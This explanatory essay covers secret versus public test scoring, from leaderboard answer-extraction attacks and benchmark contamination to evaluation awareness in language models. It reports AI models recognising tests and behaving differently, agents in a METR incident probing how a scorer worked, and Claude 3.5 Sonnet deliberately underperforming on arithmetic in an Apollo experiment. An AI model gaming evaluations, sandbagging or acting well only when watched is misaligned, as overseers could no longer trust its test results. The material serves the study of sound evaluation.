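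PageRank shows that copying by competitors and gaming need different solutions. Stanford patented PageRank and licensed it to Google, so competitors could read the formula but not use it. The patent didn't stop people from selling links. Trade-secret law doesn't prevent gaming very well either. As the Washington Monthly explains, the owner of a trade secret can sue someone who obtained it by spying or fraud, but not someone who worked it out independently. Trade-secret law therefore allows a search consultant to test his own pages to learn what Google rewards.

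Competitors and subjects also want different information. A rival lender wants the whole formula and the data behind it so that it can predict repayment as well as the original. A borrower who wants to cheat needs only one feature that raises the score and is easy to change. Telling each applicant the main reasons for a refusal gives a rival very little, but it can reveal such a feature to borrowers. Sharing the full model with a rival under a duty of confidentiality gives the rival what it needs without revealing such features to borrowers, and Mehta's order to Google relies on this difference.

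*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by publishing its formula. Under some of them, its predictions also become more accurate, whereas *Strategic Classification in the Dark* treats gaming as only adding errors. Accuracy can improve when good subjects find it easier than bad ones to respond to the formula. If a lender announced that it rewards two years of regular saving, for example, reliable borrowers could do this more easily than unreliable ones, and the feature would separate the two groups better than before. A competitor could copy the rule but couldn't use it without the savings records.

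## What happened to AI tests kept secret

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Some benchmark owners publish everything. Others use a held-out test set, which they keep from the developers and out of the training data of the systems tested. How well withholding items works depends on which of three things is adapting to the test: the company that develops the model, the process that trains it, or the model itself.

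Keeping test items secret prevents a developer from training a model directly on them. But the staff who decide what to train the model for still know that a benchmark consists of, say, repairing faults in Python programs, and they can collect thousands of similar tasks. They are like a pupil who knows the syllabus but not the exam questions. Training on these tasks has improved the model if it also gets better at repairing faults unlike those in the benchmark; otherwise, the developer has gamed the test.

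Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction raises its score. This requires no knowledge of the scoring formula. Suppose a marking program wrongly accepts any answer that ends in a certain phrase. If the model happens to produce that phrase during training, its score goes up, and the next adjustment makes the phrase more likely. Hiding the formula does almost nothing to prevent this, so the benchmark's owner has to keep the test's scores out of training.

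A model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions, its answers or discussions of both, because developers train models on much of the public internet. This is called contamination. The benchmark's owner can make it much less likely by never putting the items online. But to test a commercial model, the owner usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them. Secrecy also can't stop a model from detecting that a question it wasn't trained on looks like a test question.

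### How scores give away hidden answers

People can learn something about a hidden test's answers from scores alone. Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes/no items and tells contestants what percentage they got right. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 lists of random answers. Each list scores about 50%, typically a point or so higher or lower by chance. When a list scores 48.7%, she reverses every answer on it, and the new list would score 51.3%.

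She then takes a majority vote of all 200 lists on each item. On an average item, about 102.5 of the 200 votes are now correct. Chance shifts this number by about seven votes either way, but the majority is correct on about 64% of the items. She has learned nothing about the subject, so if her lists also covered fresh items that the scores left out, the same vote would get only 50% of those right.

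With *n* hidden items and *k* submissions, the expected score is Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The table gives the result for 1,000 items.

| Random submissions | Score on the hidden items | Score on fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 50% |
| 200 | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 50% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analysed a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. This version would reach about 60% after 200 submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works if the organiser rounds the scores, as long as the rounding error is at most 1/√*n*, or about three percentage points for 1,000 items. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places.

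A contestant who gets exact scores can change one answer at a time, and each rise or fall in the score reveals one correct answer. About 1,000 submissions would give her the whole answer key. No method could do it in fewer than about 100, because a score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most 10 bits of information and the key contains 1,000 bits.

Scores for probability forecasts can reveal answers even faster. Suppose a test has three items, and a contestant puts the odds of "yes" at 2 to 1 on one, 4 to 1 on another and 16 to 1 on the last. Under the logarithmic penalty, the eight possible sets of answers produce eight different totals, so she can work out all three answers from a single score. The rule is still proper, but she can use those answers if the organiser lets her answer the same questions again. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which studied such attacks, advises organisers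 to rank contestants only on items for which they have never reported any accuracy.

Developers can learn a hidden test without meaning to. A team that tries 200 sensible changes to a model and keeps the ones that raise its score will keep some that were merely lucky on those items. In practice, this has done less damage than theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the public rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which used fresh items. It found little evidence that contestants had adapted much to the items behind the public scores. But those contestants knew that fresh items would decide the prizes, so they had little reason to exploit the public ranking, whereas most benchmarks for AI models have no such final round.

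### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only when she beats her previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If she submitted 200 random lists, only about six would set a new record, even if no margin were required, so she would learn almost nothing from the other 194. The luckiest list would score about 54%, and combining the record-setting lists by vote would score hardly any better.

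With ordinary scoring, the attack can raise the leaderboard's error in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder, the worst possible error is roughly proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, which barely grows with more submissions. This bound holds for any contestant strategy, so the organiser can publish the whole procedure and hide only the answers. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the answers are the key, and the Ladder limits how much the scores reveal about those answers.

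The Ladder is less effective against a contestant with several accounts, because each account has its own previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items an organiser needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a different remedy, the reusable holdout, for researchers who test many ideas on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the procedure, which compares each result on the hidden items with the result on the training items. If a model gets 90% of the training items right and 89% of the hidden ones, the gap is below a set threshold, and the researcher sees only the 90%, which she could have calculated from the training items herself. If another model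 gets 95% and 84%, she sees the 84% with a little random noise added. The procedure allows a fixed number of these noisy scores, and once they are used up it gives no more results.

She therefore learns about the hidden items mainly when her model has fitted the training items too closely, which is when she needs to know. Because of the noise, replacing any one hidden item would hardly change the odds of any answer she might receive, so she can't tailor a model to individual items. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the procedure can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden items.

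Both remedies can also deprive honest developers of feedback. A team whose change really improves its model by half a percentage point may hear nothing, because the organiser can't tell so small an improvement from luck. But when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. The Ladder did no visible harm there, though it also had little to correct, because the contestants hadn't adapted much to the public items.

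### Publishing only the best score

A test with no fixed questions can still produce inflated scores if developers choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users ask any question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

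In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only certain developers knew this was possible.

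Picking the highest of several scores gives an inflated result even when the versions tested are identical. The Arena's ratings for the models that Singh and colleagues entered had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a typical error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

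The paper's simulations suggest bigger gains, but it reports their size inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Part of any such gain is real, because some versions are better by the Arena's own standard, which is user preference. The rest comes from luck and is misleading. The Arena could remove that part by scoring the chosen version only on new votes.

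Private testing also gave developers more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. They also trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with different shares from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had adapted to the Arena more than it had improved in general.

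Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company with models on the Arena, and began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models less often than competing models. They had a stake in the result, although their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The damage came from an unannounced rule about who could test what, which benefited the developers who knew about it.

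### Errors in a public benchmark and a private one

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects, and three software engineers independently checked every task before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. A model receives a description of a bug and the program from before the bug was fixed, and succeeds if its own fix passes automatic tests that it can't see while working. But the descriptions, the original fixes and the tests are all on the internet.

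OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs that used any other name. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked for all three although the description covered only one.

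OpenAI noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter that its description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 rounds. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID number.

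Contamination and faulty tests made each other worse, because a test that requires an unguessable name fails a model that reasons from the description but passes one that remembers the original repair. Leading scores had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its questioning of the models established only that they remembered some of the tasks, not how much of any score came from memory.

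OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less contamination. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for faulty tasks too.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 problems and keeps the rest private, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has access to some of the private problems that no other developer can see.

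If OpenAI had trained its models on the FrontierMath problems it had, the models should do better on those than on the ones Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives results for the hardest part of the original benchmark, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions. In two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, three of OpenAI's 28 (11%) and five of the other 20 (25%), so it did worse on the problems OpenAI had. However, eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage from training, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

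FrontierMath's bigger flaw was errors in its problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch released a new version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. All the scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If every one of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version.

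An outsider found at least one error because Epoch had published the problem. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its writer noticed that the first public example made no sense as stated. The mathematician who had written the problem confirmed that a formula in it was wrong. Apparently nobody else had reported the error, so publishing the problem didn't expose it quickly.

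| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the tasks | Anyone | Epoch and its contributors, and OpenAI for a subset |
| What the auditors reviewed | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | The whole benchmark |
| How they found errors | At least six engineers read each task | An AI-assisted review, then a human one |
| Faulty tasks | 82, or 16% of the full set | 147, or 42% of the full set |

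These figures don't show that secrecy let more errors survive. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the true share of faulty ones may be well above 16%. Checking only the tasks that a model fails also finds tests that reject correct answers but misses tests that accept wrong ones. Research-level mathematics problems may be harder to write without mistakes. For both benchmarks, the organisation that had released the tasks found most of the known errors by paying for a careful review. By then, the public benchmark had been available to the whole industry for 18 months, and most of its faults remained.

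Copies of the public tasks clearly ended up in several companies' training data. Nobody has shown the same for FrontierMath's private problems, but researchers can't easily check, because asking a model about a secret problem could reveal the problem to the model's developer. A lack of evidence of contamination therefore means less for a private benchmark than for a public one.

A few well-known benchmarks can't show whether it is better to publish a test or keep it secret, however carefully their owners audit them. Nobody ran any of them both ways, so their records don't show what is lost by keeping a test secret. The benchmarks also differ in subject, age, budget and the number of people trying to beat them, and we hear mainly about those important enough for someone to audit. A benchmark's owner could learn much more by randomly dividing one pool of tasks in half and publishing only one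 half. If models later did much better on the public half, the difference would measure the effect of publication on scores. The owner could also count the errors people had found in each half.

### When the model recognises the test

Tests of how AI systems behave rely on the model not knowing that it is being tested, just as an unannounced hygiene inspection relies on the restaurant not recognising the inspector. A model can work out that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test items before. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

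In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of AI systems, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which the AI system carried out a task on its own.

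*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers now run before releasing a model. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones. Developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in September 2026, so the best current models may score higher.

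The two teams used different transcripts and questions, so their scores of 0.83 and 0.89 don't show that awareness rose in a year. Li and colleagues found that both differences affect scores. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Models from every company also rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A researcher who took most of the real transcripts from Claude would therefore make every model look better at spotting tests.

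A model that can tell it is being tested when asked may never think about it unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI looked for unprompted awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2025 they reported that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a similar measure rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. They are also minimum estimates, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. But both show awareness growing during training, with no sign that anyone had leaked a test.

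How much this distorts a test depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it detects one. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of ordinary conversations for tests, which corresponds to a score of about 0.88 on the scale above. If it behaves well whenever it classifies a conversation as a test and badly otherwise, it will misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of ordinary conversations, so the examiner will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of four. If its behaviour doesn't depend on that classification, the test remains accurate.

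Real models seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers located the internal signals linked to awareness, strengthened or weakened them, and changed how safely the model behaved. A test can also understate a model's safety or ability. The model may behave worse because it has concluded that nothing it does in the test has real consequences, or it may deliberately score below its ability.

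Keeping the items secret does little to stop a model from recognising a test, because the model is responding to the test's general look. A better approach is to make tests more like real use. Li and colleagues designed their method partly to show which benchmarks are easiest to recognise. An examiner could use it to find and remove the clues, but would have to repeat the work as models improved.

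Hiding how a test is scored can also prompt a capable system to look for the scoring method. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved in an incident that July seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

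## AI tests whose rules are public

An examiner can put the scoring formula in the question so that a model doesn't have to guess how its answers will be scored. Others publish the procedure that generates their questions, ask about events that haven't happened yet, or accept only answers that anyone can check. These methods protect a test from a model that gains from a high score, but they do much less when the model gains from a low score or can behave well just for the test.

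### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of an answer therefore scores higher on average by giving it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

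They propose that each question should name a threshold *t* and explain the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for answering, while a model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and does better to say that it doesn't know.

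If the examiner kept the penalty for mistakes secret, a model's score would depend partly on whether it happened to answer at the right rate for that penalty. When the examiner states the penalty, one model can be the best at every threshold, because it can adjust how often it answers.

The usual formula, which counts only correct answers, can favor a model that guesses more. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions without mentioning the scoring. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone o4-mini is better, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the original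 difference in accuracy came from o4-mini's greater readiness to guess.

The same study tested whether four leading models would respond to scoring rules stated in their instructions. The rules gave partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentives. The table shows average scores on a scale where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.

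| Model | Not told the scoring | Told the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they knew the formula, whereas the students in Pittsburgh became less truthful when Danz and colleagues showed them how they would be paid for their answers. One possible reason is that the students had to interpret a payment schedule, while the models received a plain instruction about when to answer.

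The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. A public formula that rewards honesty is of limited use if the subject misjudges how likely it is to be right.

Stated scoring may have a stronger effect on developers. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four models when the scoring was unstated, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Under stated scoring, it raised their scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

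### Praise for caution or confidence

Instructions that include no numbers can also change how a model handles uncertainty. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, the same arithmetic and calendar problems with two sets of instructions. They praised caution when unsure in one set and confident, concise answers in the other. They ran each version 24 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

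At medium effort, accuracy was 62.5% whether the instructions praised caution or confidence. At high effort, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence, a difference of three answers out of 24 that could easily be chance. The model gave eight confident wrong answers with praise for confidence and four with praise for caution. This suggests that the wording affected which mistakes the model made more than which problems it could solve, but the counts are small, and other models may react differently.

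In another test from the same study, the researchers asked for academic references and accepted either up to three identifiers or a statement that the model was unsure. Every response met this standard, but nearly three-quarters contained no references. If abstaining earns as much as a right answer, a model that always abstains gets full marks. Kalai and colleagues' formula avoids this because answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model's confidence is high enough.

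### Putting the penalty into training

Developers could train a model on stated penalties as well as test it on them. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025 by putting a randomly chosen threshold in each question and rewarding the model accordingly, but their model made errors at about the same rate whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to a step in the training method that removed the effect of the penalty.

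In that method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the difference between an answer's reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and four of eight answers are right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, which again gives +1 and −1. The model receives the same training signal in both cases, although the penalty is nine times larger in the second.

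Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, but they were rare. He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because large penalties there can make training unstable. A model with 4 billion parameters then learned to abstain on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at a threshold of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

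An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% required by the highest threshold. The shortfall was much greater on obscure facts. On one set of such questions, a larger model trained the same way got only 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the required level. The researchers had trained it on mathematics and on questions that involve combining facts, and what it learned about its own reliability evidently did not carry over well to obscure facts.

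Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a different method in 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward uses a proper scoring rule. The reward is one point for a right answer minus the quadratic penalty, or *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The quadratic penalty alone would make a bad reward. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, a model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported with 70% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.21, so the wrong answer would score better. Adding the point for a right answer fixes this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most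 likely to be right. Adding the point would not fix the logarithmic penalty. If the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, giving it with 20% confidence has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

The two training methods are closely related, because asking a model for its confidence is like giving it every stated-penalty test at once. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer only if the model's stated confidence *q* is at least *t*. An accepted answer scores 1 − *t* if right and −*t* if wrong, which is the stated-penalty formula multiplied by 1 − *t*. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score over all thresholds is *qy* − *q*²/2. Doubling this gives *y* − (*q* − *y*)², the formula for scoring a stated confidence.

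In a comparison by He and colleagues, their smaller model met the requested accuracy more closely than a model trained to report confidence, but had a lower overall score. Their larger model did better on both measures. The model trained to report confidence gave only confidence levels such as 0.7 or 0.8, never 0.75, so an examiner could not use its answers to set a finer threshold.

### A public recipe for fresh questions

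A stated penalty doesn't prevent contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers can be both confident and right. An examiner can deal with this by publishing the procedure that generates questions and running it again for each test. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test called ArxivRollBench this way and compared it to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each letter of a message with a letter from a random key as long as the message. If the sender never uses the key again, an intercepted message reveals nothing except its length.

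Every six months, a program creates new questions from recent research papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the passage that comes next. The questions, like the key to a cipher, stay secret until the test. Afterwards the researchers publish them so that others can check the results, and never use them again.

Generating questions at random could make the scores unreliable. To check this, Liang and colleagues generated the test 32 times from the same papers and gave every version to one small model, whose scores had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The test's rankings of models also agreed fairly well with those on Chatbot Arena, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.76 depending on the type of question. However, Singh and colleagues found that private testing had distorted the Arena's ratings, which makes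 this agreement weaker evidence for the test.

The researchers also measure how much better a model does on well-known public benchmarks than on the fresh questions. For a single pair of tests, they divide the difference between the two scores by the average of the two. A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the fresh one gets 40/60, or 0.67. If most models get about 0.3 on the same pair, the public questions have probably influenced that model's training. The 0.67 alone doesn't prove contamination, because the fresh test may be harder.

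The comparison with the one-time pad overstates the test's security in two ways. The papers are public before the test, so a model may be able to find the sentences in their original order by searching the web, or may have been trained on them if its training data is recent enough. A one-time pad also works because every key is equally likely, but next year's questions will look very much like this year's, so a developer can still train for them.

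### Questions about the future

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, asks models for the probability of future events. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices. It grades the forecasts with the quadratic rule once the outcomes are known.

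In October 2025, the institute gave average penalties of 0.081 to human forecasters with excellent records and 0.101 to the best language model, GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% would give a penalty of 0.25. If the human forecasters had known the exact probabilities, the extra 0.02 would mean that the model was typically wrong by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. The institute projected at the time that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably overstate the gap today.

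The main drawback of this protection is delay. A forecast of next year's inflation can't be scored in time to help decide whether to release a model next week. Small differences in skill also take many questions to detect. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' penalties varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 400 unrelated questions, the average difference will have a standard error of 0.01, so a real gap of 0.02 is only just distinguishable from luck. The number needed in practice is higher because many questions are related. For example, one financial crisis can determine the answers to dozens of them.

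An examiner can save time by asking about past events that happened after the model's training data ends, but a web search may then find an article that reveals the answers. Even with future events, a model can often score well by copying the current market price without working anything out. An examiner who wants to measure the model's own judgment therefore has to hide the price or give credit only for improving on it.

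### Answers that anyone can check

Some tests can publish the questions, the formula and the method of checking, because a correct answer is valuable however the model found it. Formally verified proofs are the clearest example. Programs such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a precise language and reject the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before, so a model can't pass with persuasive writing or by appealing to a grader's habits. Proof checkers are more demanding than the automatic tests in programming benchmarks, which only try a program on certain inputs.

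The weak point is the statement to be proved. An examiner must translate the problem into the formal language, and a small mistake can make the problem easier or change its meaning. In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a well-known set of competition problems, and found that the formal statement differed from the ordinary one in more than half of them. Many of these differences were small. But a checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to read the statements carefully.

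An AI test can use unsolved problems, whose answers nobody knows but whose proposed solutions can be checked. In September 2026, Epoch AI released a set of 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Unlike Epoch's FrontierMath questions, these need no answer key, so developers cannot obtain one. Even if a developer trained a model specially for one of the problems, a valid proof from that model would still be new mathematics.

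It is hard to establish that a problem is still open, though. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions already in print. The site had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Finding the papers was useful, but it takes a different ability from solving the problems.

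Open problems are also a coarse measure. A score of zero doesn't separate a good model from a poor one, because every problem in the set may be too hard for anyone to solve. A success doesn't show how many attempts the developer made or how much help the model had. Each problem can be used only once, because the published solution can enter the next model's training data.

### Models that predict one another's answers

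Many useful questions have no outcome or proof to check an answer against. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, grading one report by how well it predicts another. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is before and after seeing one of the others. The score for the model whose answer was shown is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first.

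Suppose the expert gives model B's answer a probability of 20%, and raises this to 60% after seeing model A's answer. Model A scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If A's answer is too vague to change the estimate, A scores 0, and if it misleads the expert into lowering the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69. The expert's own score is the logarithm of the probabilities it gave. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expert does best by reporting its real estimates.

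The paper reports that this reward can repair a model deliberately trained to give false answers. A model with 8 billion parameters regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert that produced the reward was about 60 times smaller. This matters because the most capable models may soon give answers that no available grader can check.

The method also handles the empty agreements that trouble simpler versions of peer prediction. If every model answers "it depends", the expert soon predicts that answer, and seeing it again doesn't change the expert's predictions. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Language models often learn from much the same text, so two of them may have picked up the same unusual falsehood, and each one's answer then helps to predict the other's. When the scores serve as a training reward, the theory makes honesty only locally optimal, meaning that small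 changes away from it don't increase the reward, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach honesty from every starting point.

### Training for a known method

Developers can prepare for the method of any of these tests, even if nobody can prepare for the answers. Liang and colleagues call one version of this "biased overtraining", where a developer improves a model in the areas that benchmarks cover and neglects the rest. They look for it by comparing a model's scores across subjects. But their question generator is public, so a developer could run it on a million old papers and train a model on the results. The model would then improve in every subject, so the comparison would show nothing unusual.

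Stated penalties have a similar weakness. A developer could train a model to admit uncertainty whenever a question includes a threshold, but still guess when an ordinary user asks the same thing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that tests with unstated scoring are closer to real use in this respect. Models do respond to exam-style wording. When Ahmed and colleagues used a test-style prompt that asked for careful working, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning grew by about 300 characters or more, and the share of answer-only responses fell by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium effort and 12 at high effort.

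An examiner can check whether a model was trained narrowly for a test by measuring the same quality in a second way. If the model admits uncertainty when a question states a penalty for wrong answers, the examiner can ask similar questions in ordinary language and count the confident errors. If it does well at reordering sentences from papers, the examiner can ask it to explain those papers. The second measurement works best when the developer hasn't had time to train for it, so an examiner who publishes one method may still want to keep changing the other.

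### When a low score pays

A stated penalty makes honesty the best way to earn points, but points have no value in themselves to a model. During training, a higher score changes the model whether or not it has any aims. In a later test, the score usually has no effect on the model, and the model follows the scoring instructions because it was trained to follow instructions. If its instructions or training also give it a reason to score badly, it may act on that reason instead.

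In 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test and left a document where the model would read it. When the document made a good result desirable, the model got 99% of the answers right. When the document said that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills, it got 34%. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is called strategic underperformance. The experiment shows that a model can do this when it has a reason to, but because the researchers supplied the reason, it doesn't show that the model had a lasting wish to keep its skills.

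No public scoring formula can prevent a strong subject from passing for a weak one, as also happens with golf handicaps. A safety test can't promise that a high score will have no consequences, because the examiner needs to act on the result.

An AI that deliberately answers questions wrong may be detected if it scores well below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 10,000. A score that low suggests that the subject knew the answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this kind of test to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. But a subject who knows how the test works can avoid detection by aiming for 25.

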